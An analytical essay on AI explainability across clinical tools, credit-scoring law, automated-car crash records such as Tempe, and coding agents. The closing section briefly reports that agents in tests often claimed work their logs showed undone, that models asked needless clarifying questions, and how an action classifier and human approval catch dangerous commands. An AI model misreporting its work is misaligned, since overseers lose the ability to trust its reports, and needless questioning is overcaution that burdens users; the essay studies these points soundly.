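If a system has proved accurate in good trials, it may not matter that nobody can explain its outputs. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025), a review of 34 publications, identifies the philosopher Alex John London as a leading advocate of this view. London points out that doctors prescribe lithium without knowing exactly why it works. Theories can also mislead. Surgeons long removed as much tissue as possible from patients with breast cancer because they believed this would prevent its return, until trials showed they were wrong. On this view, choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to understand puts patients at risk for little benefit.

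A second argument is that current explanations, which often only approximate how a system works, are not good enough to rely on. Gerdes quotes advocates of validation who conclude that, without substantial advances, doctors should treat AI systems as black boxes and justify their use by "reliable and experimentally confirmed performance".

#### Shifting populations

Critics reply that the comparison with drugs is too generous, because a drug's effects usually carry over from one hospital to another better than a model's accuracy does. Blackman and Veerapen cite a retinopathy model that outperformed specialists during development. At a hospital in Thailand, it could not grade many of the photographs because the lighting was poor.

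Explaining each output would not have fixed the lighting. Blackman and Veerapen argue that doctors instead need to know how developers built and tested a system, so that they can judge whether it suits their patients. This is a good answer, but it means that validation has to continue while the system is in use. Hillis, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology*, note that regulators approve most radiology AI on the basis of existing data. Later surveillance focuses on malfunctions and serious harm, not on whether the system stays accurate. Drugs, by contrast, often undergo further trials and monitoring after approval, and some have been withdrawn as a result. Anyone who defends black boxes by comparing them with drugs should accept similar monitoring.

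#### Faults that validation misses

A model can also pass an accuracy test and still be dangerous. One well-known model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was accurate in its data because hospitals had given the patients with asthma intensive care. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed intensive care, it could have denied new patients with asthma the treatment that had kept earlier ones alive.

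London replies that the model's predictions answered a different question, and that even a simple system would have learned the danger from fuller data on treatment. That may be true, but someone has to notice the problem first. An account of how the model treats asthma would reveal it, while an overall accuracy figure would not. Developers and regulators therefore have good reason to examine how a system works before anyone uses it, which doesn't require an explanation for every patient.

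#### Consent

Patients have never had to understand how a treatment works to consent to it, only its risks and benefits. Defenders of black boxes think the same should apply to AI. This seems inadequate in a case Gerdes describes, where an accurate but opaque system recommends removing both of a patient's breasts. Without knowing why the system recommended this, the doctor can't discuss with her whether it fits her circumstances and values.

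Screening requires less explanation from the system because a positive result leads to an examination, and the specialist can explain the findings before the patient agrees to treatment. To consent to the risk of a wrong result, the patient needs honestly reported error rates more than an account of the system's reasoning.

#### Delegates and advisers

The argument for validation is stronger for a delegate than for an adviser, because a trial of a delegate measures the result patients will receive. When a system only advises, a trial of its accuracy leaves out what the person does with the advice.

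Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a black-box system in Copenhagen that listened to emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests. It recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, and faster. Yet in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more cardiac arrests than those who worked without them. Hildt suggests that the lack of explanation may have made dispatchers reluctant to trust the system, but poor training and frequent false alarms could also explain the result. Whatever the cause, the system's accuracy alone did not predict its benefit. A system that advises people needs a trial with its users, and that trial should test whether explanations help them.

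Blackman and Veerapen reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They accept black-box advisers but argue that European fundamental rights and fair procedure rule out autonomous black boxes, because patients must be able to understand and challenge decisions about their care. The CE certificates for ChestLink and Vara do not settle this objection, because certification concerns safety and performance, while the objection is about fairness rather than accuracy. The objection has less force when a person can easily get a doctor to look again. It would be much harder to answer if a system chose the treatment itself, or if patients it had cleared could not get a second reading.

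## Credit scores that decide the outcome

European law gives people a right to challenge some automated decisions, and two of the main rulings on that right concern credit scores. If a bank or phone company turns down nearly everyone with a low score, the score in effect determines the outcome, even though it looks like advice from the company that calculated it.

### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA is a private German company that supplies businesses with scores predicting, for example, whether someone will repay a loan. It bases each prediction on how people with similar characteristics have behaved. After SCHUFA supplied negative information about a woman known in court papers as OQ, a lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors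 and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

That last point mattered because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If only the bank decided, SCHUFA had no duties under Article 22. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and on appeal a court in Wiesbaden put the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

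The CJEU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, that a credit score can itself be an automated decision. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA profiles people automatically. The effect on OQ was significant because, according to the Wiesbaden court, a bank that receives an insufficient score refuses the loan "in almost all cases".

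The ruling applies where the lender "draws strongly" on the score to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Elsewhere the CJEU says such a score plays a "determining role". The court sets no percentage for either phrase, so it is unclear how the ruling applies to a lender that overrules one low score in five. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* summarises the finding as bank staff following the scores in almost all credit decisions. This slightly overstates the finding, which covers only low scores. A bank could refuse nearly everyone with a low score and still examine the other applications closely.

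The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank generally couldn't, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring. That court had serious doubts, because the German provision regulates the use of scores but not their creation.

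A score can therefore legally count as a decision even if a bank employee looks at every application. The test is how much the score influences the outcome, which depends on the bank as well as on SCHUFA.

### What the company has to explain

In the next case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit company Dun & Bradstreet had judged her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic involved, as Article 15 of the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The company argued that it had told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret.

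It had told her little of use. It said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed suggested that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the assessment that had lost her the contract. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling, and she had to sue again.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court recommended giving CK much more: the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

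In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough on its own, because few people could use either to work out why they were refused. But a company can't use the complexity of its system as a reason not to explain a decision.

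The purpose of the explanation determines what it must contain. According to the CJEU, people need to understand the reasons for an automated decision before they can give their point of view or contest it. They must at least be able to tell which of their personal data the company used. For profiling like CK's, the court suggested it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

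The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement, so a company cannot comply by giving a clear, plausible account of some other calculation. But applicants can rarely tell whether an explanation is faithful. CK had grounds for suspicion only because a very good score was inconsistent with a refusal.

Someone other than the applicant may therefore need to see the formula. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides what the applicant may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. This arrangement is sensible because an authority can hire an expert to test the formula and the applicant still gets an account she can read.

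It can also be slow. The CJEU ruled more than five years after the first Austrian court found in CK's favour, and it sent the case back to Vienna. Few people would litigate for that long over €10 a month, so a right to an explanation is much more useful if companies comply without a lawsuit.

### What an applicant can use

The doctors in the earlier sections could compare advice with a scan or a clinical study, and the US medical software rule assumes a reader with that kind of training. A loan applicant usually can't judge a scoring model. But she knows her own history, such as whether she missed a payment in March, so she can check the facts that went into the score if someone tells her which ones mattered.

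In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) distinguish three uses for an explanation: understanding a decision, contesting it and altering future decisions. They propose counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to be different to change the outcome. The applicant doesn't need to understand the model to use such an explanation, and the company doesn't have to publish the model.

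An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a lender uses the formula

score = 26 + 2 × (monthly income in hundreds of euros) − 4 × (debt in thousands of euros) − 8 × (missed payments in the past year)

and lends to anyone who scores at least 50. An applicant earns €2,400 a month, owes €6,000 and has one missed payment on file. Her score is

26 + 48 − 24 − 8 = 42

and the lender refuses. Both of these counterfactuals are true:

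- With a debt of €4,000 instead of €6,000, she would have got the loan (26 + 48 − 16 − 8 = 50).
- With no missed payment on file, she would have got the loan (26 + 48 − 24 − 0 = 50).

She can repay the debt, and she can check whether the missed payment was recorded correctly. If the record is wrong, she can have it corrected and qualify immediately. But if the lender tells her only about the debt, she may spend a year repaying €2,000 and never learn of the mistake. If the record is correct, the debt is more useful to know about, because if she knew only about the missed payment, all she could do is wait for it to drop off her file.

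Whoever chooses the counterfactual therefore influences what she does next, and the lender has little reason to choose the one that might expose an error. Requiring the lender to report the smallest change would not solve this, because there is no obvious way to compare €2,000 of debt with one missed payment.

Counterfactuals can also leave out other factors in the formula. Suppose the formula starts from 34 instead of 26 but deducts 8 points for living in certain districts, including hers. Her score is still 42 and both statements are still true, but neither shows that she would also have got the loan at a different address. German law bars companies from basing a score on address data alone and requires them to notify people before using it in one.

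So a counterfactual can be faithful and still mislead by omission. Giving only one would probably also fall short of the CJEU's requirement that people understand which of their data the company used. A better explanation would list the data and give every change that would have been enough on its own to alter the decision. The original example has only one other such change, an income of €2,800. With hundreds of inputs, the lender would have to choose what to include, and for someone far below the threshold, there might be no single change that would be enough.

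A counterfactual doesn't guarantee future approval either. If the applicant's income falls by €100 a month while she repays the €2,000, she will score only 48. The lender may also have changed its formula by then. Applicants who plan to apply again need to know whether the same rule will still apply, but to contest a decision they need to know how the lender reached it at the time.

### When the score is only one consideration

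The GDPR rulings don't cover people whose lender gives the score some weight but does not draw strongly on it. The EU AI Act's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) can cover them. It applies when an organisation makes a decision "on the basis of" the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 also covers decision support, because the decision doesn't have to be automated.

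The organisation must explain the main elements of its decision and "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure". A bank would have to tell an applicant whether a low score triggered the refusal or whether an employee weighed it against other evidence. She would then know whether to dispute the score or the employee's judgement. But the duty falls on the bank, not on the company that made the score. The bank may be able to explain what it did with the score but not why the score was low, so the gap that worried the judges in the SCHUFA case could reappear.

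*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), argues that the Dun & Bradstreet ruling should also guide the interpretation of Article 86, since both concern "meaningful" explanations. BEUC wants companies to explain such decisions without waiting for a request, and in enough detail for people to recognise a breach of the AI Act and complain about it. This would strengthen the right, but the comparison has limits because the GDPR refers to the logic involved in an automated decision, while Article 86 refers to the system's role, which a bank could arguably describe without explaining the system's logic.

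Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC notes that this excludes cases where the GDPR's right to an explanation applies. The SCHUFA ruling brought many influential credit scores under the GDPR, so Article 86 covers fewer credit decisions than it otherwise would.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but amendments that the European Union adopted that summer postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. For credit scoring and the other uses that Article 86 covers, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027. Until then, a lender could argue that its system isn't legally high-risk and that it owes no explanation under Article 86.

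The amended Act covers a high-risk system already in use before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank that kept its existing scoring model could therefore remain outside Article 86 for years.

### Reasons for refusal in the US

US law is simpler because the duty to explain a credit decision does not depend on whether a person or a program made it. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, creditors must give specific reasons in *adverse-action notices* when they refuse credit or take certain other adverse actions.

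The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, issued two pieces of guidance on what this means for AI. *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) states that the duty still applies when an algorithm is too complex for the creditor to identify its reasons accurately. In effect, creditors can't lawfully refuse people using a model they can't explain. *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023) adds that creditors may not tick a reason on the agency's sample form if it does not accurately describe why they refused. The law firm Venable (2023) cites an example from Regulation B, in which a creditor that considers only bank references should give the reason as "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

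The CFPB withdrew both documents in May 2025, along with 65 others. In *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the agency said it wanted to issue guidance only if it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and said it would not prioritise enforcement against companies that departed from the guidance in the meantime.

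The duty remains. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) points out that the withdrawal did not change the statute, Regulation B or its official interpretations, and that the CFPB did not criticise the reasoning in any particular document. Lawyers can still make the same arguments in court. But a creditor that gives vague reasons now faces less risk of action by the CFPB.

Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes that took effect on 21 July 2026, none of them to adverse-action notices. One removed the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be unlawful because it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even unintentionally. An applicant who receives an accurate reason for her refusal still can't tell whether the same rule excludes one group far more often than another, because that takes data on many applicants.

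| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 | US adverse-action notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Automated decisions, including scores on which a lender draws strongly | Significant decisions based on a high-risk system's output | Credit refusals and certain other adverse actions |
| Who explains | Whoever makes the automated decision, including a scoring company | The organisation using the system | The creditor |
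| What they explain | How they actually used the person's data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The specific reasons |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Formally in force, but the high-risk rules start in December 2027 | In force, but the CFPB has withdrawn its guidance on AI |

In the invented example, a US notice might list "level of debt" and "missed payment" as the reasons. This would direct the applicant to both facts, which is better than a single counterfactual about the debt. But she would not learn that repaying €2,000 would have been enough.

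### Human review in name only

The SCHUFA ruling makes it harder for lenders to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the score indicates. Under the ruling, whether Article 22 applies depends on how strongly the lender draws on the score, not on whether a person was involved.

A reviewer who almost always agrees with a credit score may still be checking each case carefully. Suppose 97 of every 100 automatic refusals are justified. A careful reviewer would confirm 97, but so would a careless one who overturned three at random. To tell the two reviewers apart, someone has to know which refusals were wrong.

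Mistaken refusals are particularly hard to detect in lending because the lender's own data contains almost no evidence of them. A lender finds out when a borrower doesn't repay, but an applicant it turns down never gets the chance to show that she would have repaid. Complaints from applicants are one of the few ways to discover these mistakes, which is a good reason to give applicants an explanation even if it comes too late to affect the first decision.

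The experiments with doctors give some reason to doubt routine review. Trained specialists often accepted wrong advice even with the scan in front of them, and a loan officer who sees only a score and a form has less to check the score against. But none of those experiments involved loan officers, and how the review is done may matter. Berger and colleagues studied a scheme that sends disagreements to a second person, and it improved on ordinary advice. In the Milan mammography experiment, recording an opinion before seeing the AI's made little difference. An independent opinion may be of little use unless a disagreement leads to a second look.

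The review that Article 22 guarantees is more likely to work than a routine sign-off. It takes place only when an applicant objects, so the reviewer has fewer cases and may receive evidence that the model never had. In the example, the applicant could send a bank statement showing that she paid on time. A reviewer with the authority to correct the record and recalculate the score would then find that she qualifies. The right to a review would help her very little if the reviewer lacked that authority, or if no explanation had mentioned the missed payment.

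Lenders could also test their reviewers the way researchers have tested radiologists, by adding files with known errors and counting how many of those errors the reviewers catch. A regulator would learn more from that count than from an assurance that a person looks at every case.

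## Partly automated cars: what the driver and the crash investigator need

A driver who has to correct an automated car may have only a second or two to do it, while a loan applicant can take weeks to study the reasons for a refusal. If the driver fails and the car crashes, investigators may spend more than a year working out what happened.

Beaudouin and colleagues give the example of a car that does not slow for a cyclist. The driver, who can't follow the workings of several subsystems while driving, needs only a warning that the car has not recognised the cyclist. The investigator needs a full record, since an indication that there was an obstacle is not enough to find a fault.

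The length of an explanation should depend more on how much time the reader has than on her expertise. Even the engineer who designed the car would want a short message while driving it and the full record the next day. Its content should depend on its purpose. The driver has to choose what to do, so she needs to know about the road and whether she or the car is in control, while the investigator has to find the cause of the crash, which may be a design decision made long before the trip.

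However, a car cannot warn the driver about a cyclist it has not detected at all. The manufacturer could display everything the car has detected, so that a missing cyclist stands out, but the driver would have to keep comparing the screen with the road. A warning is more feasible when the car has detected something but keeps reclassifying it, as happened in the crash described below.

### Telling the driver what the car is doing, or why

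Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, tested short spoken messages on 64 university students in a driving simulator at Stanford. The students drove a 12-kilometre course themselves, but the car braked automatically when an obstacle such as debris or a jaywalker suddenly appeared. The car's role was closer to partner than to full delegation, because the student kept steering while the car braked.

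About a second before the car braked, one group of 16 heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard both pieces of information in one sentence, and the fourth heard nothing.

Students who heard only what the car was doing drove over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, and those who also heard the reason did so 1.06 times. Among students who did not hear "Car is braking", hearing the reason made no difference to their driving. Students who heard a reason rated the system as more intelligent, helpful and reliable. Students felt best when they heard only the reason and most anxious when they heard both parts, although those who heard both drove most safely.

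Koo and colleagues suggest that the message "Car is braking" implied that the car was in charge, so students became passive even about steering, which the car never controlled. They recommend telling drivers what the car is doing and why in critical situations, and only why at other times.

The evidence for this is fairly weak. The team compared six measures of safe driving, including collisions and missed stop signs, and found a significant effect only on road-edge excursions. The published test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.011, which would narrowly miss significance after the usual correction for six comparisons. All the participants were under 30.

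The experiment doesn't test the cyclist example either, because the car responded to every sudden obstacle. Like the studies in which doctors saw only correct advice, it can't show whether a message helps people catch the system's mistakes.

### When control passes back

In some cars, the driver may do something else until the system signals her to take over. The system is a delegate until the handover. After that she is driving, perhaps with some automatic assistance. She needs to know immediately that she is in control, because if she thinks the car is still steering, no one will be steering it. She also needs to know what lies ahead, how long she has, and which functions still work.

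New United Nations rules address the first of these needs. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, a system that relies on a person as backup must check that the person is ready before it transfers control. If the person doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a safe state. This is sensible because a message is useless to someone who is asleep or absorbed in a film.

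Recent experiments have focused on the driver's condition and the time available to take over. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) measured how 41 drivers aged 20 to 35 drove in the first seconds after resuming control, when their grasp of the situation changes quickly and the risk is high. The drivers used a full-size simulator and received takeover prompts on a touchscreen.

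In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), an experiment at Delft University of Technology, each participant took over driving nine times, across three traffic densities and three distracting tasks. The requests to take over came at random moments so that participants couldn't anticipate them. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) used the same kind of nine-condition design to examine how drivers' situational awareness and spare mental capacity affect their reaction times and the quality of the takeover. *When Context Dominates* (2026) combined two hazards, an unexpected pedestrian and a crash, with three levels of distraction.

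These last three designs vary the traffic, the hazard or the distraction but keep the wording of the request the same, so they can help engineers decide how early to warn a driver, but not what the warning should contain. The experiment by Koo and colleagues gives more direct evidence about content, though its participants were already driving when they heard the message.

### The crash in Tempe

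On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee was in the driver's seat to supervise the system. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence from the car's logs:

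| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | What the system predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Predicted no conflict |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Predicted that it would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternating with unknown object | Predicted that it would stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | The same two predictions, in turn |
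| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Registered an emergency and held back braking for one second, without an alert |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown |

The car had therefore detected the woman in good time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Three features of the design explain why it did not brake for her. The software made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Whenever it changed an object's classification, it discarded its record of the object's earlier movements, so it repeatedly treated her as a new object. Once it registered an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber told investigators that it had added this delay because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres.

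Investigators can use such a log to estimate the effect of the delay. When the suppression began, the car was travelling at 43 mph, about 22 metres from the point of impact. Police determined that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which implies a stopping distance of about 21 metres. This rough calculation ignores the time brakes take to reach full force, but it suggests that immediate full braking could have avoided the collision or made it much less severe. Uber's software limited braking to 0.71 g and restricted how abruptly braking could begin.

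The reconstruction was useful beyond this one case. Uber changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it, and to apply the maximum allowed braking even when braking could no longer prevent a collision.

### What the safety driver was shown

The operator had a tablet that displayed the route and the car's movement but did not warn her that the software kept reclassifying an object ahead. Uber expected her to intervene only if a collision was imminent, not merely because the system had misclassified something. Uber also gave her no alert when the emergency began.

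She was also not watching the road. Video from inside the car shows that she was looking down towards the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her phone records show she was streaming a television programme. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up again with one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman.

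Nineteen minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the system alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. This gives some idea of how much warning she needed. A car at 44 mph covers about 59 metres in three seconds, but the final alert came less than 4 metres before the impact.

An alert at the start of the emergency would also have been too late if she had again needed three seconds to react, though she might have reacted faster to an urgent alarm. To give her three seconds' warning, the system would have had to alert her while it was still alternating between "vehicle" and "unknown object" and predicting no collision. Alerts that early would probably often sound for harmless objects, and drivers might learn to ignore them.

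The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. This operator had three weeks of training and had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and investigators ruled out inexperience and poor knowledge of the system as factors. An expert radiologist who knows a tool's weak spots might be able to do without explanations, but such knowledge does not protect a supervisor who has stopped looking. Investigators called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which can develop as people get used to a system that rarely requires them to intervene.

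### What new cars must record

SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), an engineering standard, notes that the driving system could hold the only direct record of a collision. Regulators have therefore begun to require a recorder called a data storage system for automated driving.

UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without continuous input from the driver, already requires a recorder. It has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations. In June 2026 a UN forum approved broader rules for automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that these rules also require a recorder and call for driving at least as safe as a competent human's.

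Draft UN Regulation 185, one version of the new rules, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

The *DSSAD guidance document* from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum, recommends a list of events with their times, such as when someone switched the system on or off. It also recommends a continuous record of the car's motion and sensor information around a trigger such as a collision. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from the British transport research organisation TRL, adds that the recorder logs whether the system asked the person to take over. That entry would help settle a dispute in which the driver and the manufacturer each claim that the other was in control.

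According to UNECE, a working group has also agreed to require camera images from seven seconds before a trigger to seven seconds after it. In Tempe, this window would have included the first detection of the pedestrian, 5.6 seconds before impact. A similar window for the camera inside the car would have left out most of the operator's 23 downward glances in the last three minutes.

Longer records cost more and can conflict with privacy law. Beaudouin and colleagues cite a proposal for a flight recorder for autonomous systems, which in a car could store only the last three hours of driving. Three hours would have been more than enough in Tempe, where the car had been on public roads for 39 minutes. CLEPA, the European car-parts suppliers' association, warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that excessive data retention would raise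 storage costs and complicate vehicle design. The objection is reasonable for data that nobody would use, but the Tempe investigation shows that data from the few minutes before the trigger can matter.

Investigators also need to be able to get the data. In Tempe, Uber supplied the data on how its software had classified the pedestrian. Investigators could check the car's speed and movement against Volvo's separate recorders, but those did not record the classifications. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* says that recorder data must be retrievable through an interface that follows a publicly available standard. This should make investigators less dependent on the manufacturer, though they may still need its help to interpret the data.

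### What a log can and cannot establish

A log is good evidence of what a system did and when, and sometimes of what a person did. The Tempe operator told investigators that she had been interacting with the tablet moments before the crash, but the tablet's data show that she had not touched it for about 19 minutes.

The car's recording is weaker evidence of what a person could have seen. In the video from the forward-facing cameras, the pedestrian becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that visibility was considerably better than it appears in the video. Anyone judging the operator from the recording alone might have excused her too easily.

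If a car never detects an object, it can't warn the driver about it, and its list of detections won't include the object. Camera images let an investigator compare what was on the road with what the system registered.

A log also does not contain the reasons behind a design. The Tempe data show that braking did not begin during the last second before the alert, but investigators needed Uber's account of the system to learn that the delay was deliberate. An accountability explanation must therefore combine a local record of the event with a global account of how the system works. The same is likely true of software agents' action logs.

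Investigators need a simulation to find out what would have happened with a different design. Uber's system automatically switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with these features switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. This is a counterfactual explanation of the crash, but it comes from Volvo and favours Volvo's product, and it assumes that the sensors worked perfectly.

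A log does not establish who is responsible. UNECE says the recorder's main purpose is to monitor safety and identify when the system was in control, and that liability is only a possible further use. The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

The investigators named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. The second-by-second log could not have supported the finding about supervision, so they had to examine how the company was run. They found that Uber could check its operators' behaviour after each trip but rarely did.

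## Software agents that act on a person's behalf

A software agent can leave both a log of every action and a report that it writes itself. The log is often too long to read comfortably, so people tend to rely on the report. In recent tests, agents often reported work that, according to the logs, they had not done.

These agents are language models connected to tools. A chatbot only writes an answer, while an agent can edit files, run commands or fill in web forms, and it uses each result to choose its next step. Suppose a developer at an online shop tells an agent to fix a bug that charges some customers twice, and then to deploy the fix (put it into use on the live site). Nobody reviews each edit before the agent makes it, so for most of the task the agent is a delegate. It can still explain itself at three moments:

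- Before starting, it gives its plan and assumptions. It will make the payment code look for an earlier charge, and it assumes that the developer doesn't want it to issue refunds.
- During the work, it asks permission before a step that nobody can undo, such as deleting the duplicate payment records.
- Afterwards, it reports which files it changed, which tests it ran and which version is now live.

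### The case for more explanation

Jang and Sundar (2026), in *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, argue that as agents become more autonomous, people need less routine back-and-forth with them but more explanation. People now have to understand what a system did as well as how it produced an answer, and a mistake in an early step can spread through all the later ones. Jang and Sundar propose three types of explanation:

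- *Action-process* explanations show how the agent interpreted the goal, what it did, in what order and why.
- *Uncertainty* explanations set out what the agent assumed, what it doesn't know and where its result is least reliable.
- *Coordination* explanations show how several agents divided the work and how they settled disagreements.

The third type matters if, for example, one agent writes the shop's fix and another reviews it. The developer may trust the fix more because two agents agree on it, but their agreement is weak evidence that the fix works if both run on the same model and miss the same errors.

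Jang and Sundar recommend that agents show people the planned steps before starting work and most of the uncertainties during or after it. They also recommend letting users choose which explanations they see and when, because too many can overwhelm people. They say ChatGPT's agent mode already shows more steps than anyone can review.

Rosenfeld and Richardson took almost the opposite view from Jang and Sundar, particularly of machines whose reasons are obvious. An agent's reasons are seldom obvious, because a one-line instruction leaves it to decide many details that the person never mentioned. Jang and Sundar's position is therefore more plausible for agents. But theirs is a position paper with no experiment, so the evidence that such explanations help has to come from elsewhere.

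### Plans and assumptions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3 percent of its requests to take a particular action. This suggests that many users read the plans, though a rejected plan isn't necessarily a bad one, since the user may have changed their mind after seeing it.

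A plan also concerns the decisions people usually want to make. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, estimates that people make about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. The shop's developer knows whether the company wants to refund customers, which the agent can't find out from the code.

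But agents make many of their assumptions only after the work has started. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company tried Magentic-UI, an agent that shows users an editable plan and then browses the web. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price.

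A plan written in advance would not have mentioned the missing price. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite an experiment by He and others, in which involving users in planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately. A plan can prevent a misunderstanding about the goal, but users can't tell from it whether the agent will carry out each step correctly.

Asking about every uncertainty as it arises soon burdens the user. The models in *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), a laboratory study, asked for clarification on 82 to 93 percent of requests that were already clear. If only one draft is addressed to Sam, for example, an agent told to send it shouldn't ask which draft to send. Participants in the Magentic-UI study liked clarifying questions and wanted more of them, but some preferred to get them all at once. That suggests the agent should ask the important questions together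 before starting and list its smaller assumptions in the final report.

### Asking permission

Many agents ask permission before they run a command. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of these requests. The rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are safe. Similarly, a loan officer who confirms nearly every refusal isn't necessarily careless.

Anthropic therefore ran a more direct test. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

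An automated classifier that checks each action before it runs blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89.0 percent. The testers caught six of the 116 it let through, so requiring a person's approval as well would have raised the share caught only to 89.6 percent.

The company published these results when it made the classifier the default for most individual and team subscribers, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The testers weren't risking their own code, and a developer might be more careful with her employer's payment system. But developers would have to be much more careful than the testers to bring the 13.6 percent rate to an acceptable level. The announcement also omits the share of safe commands that the classifier blocked in this test.

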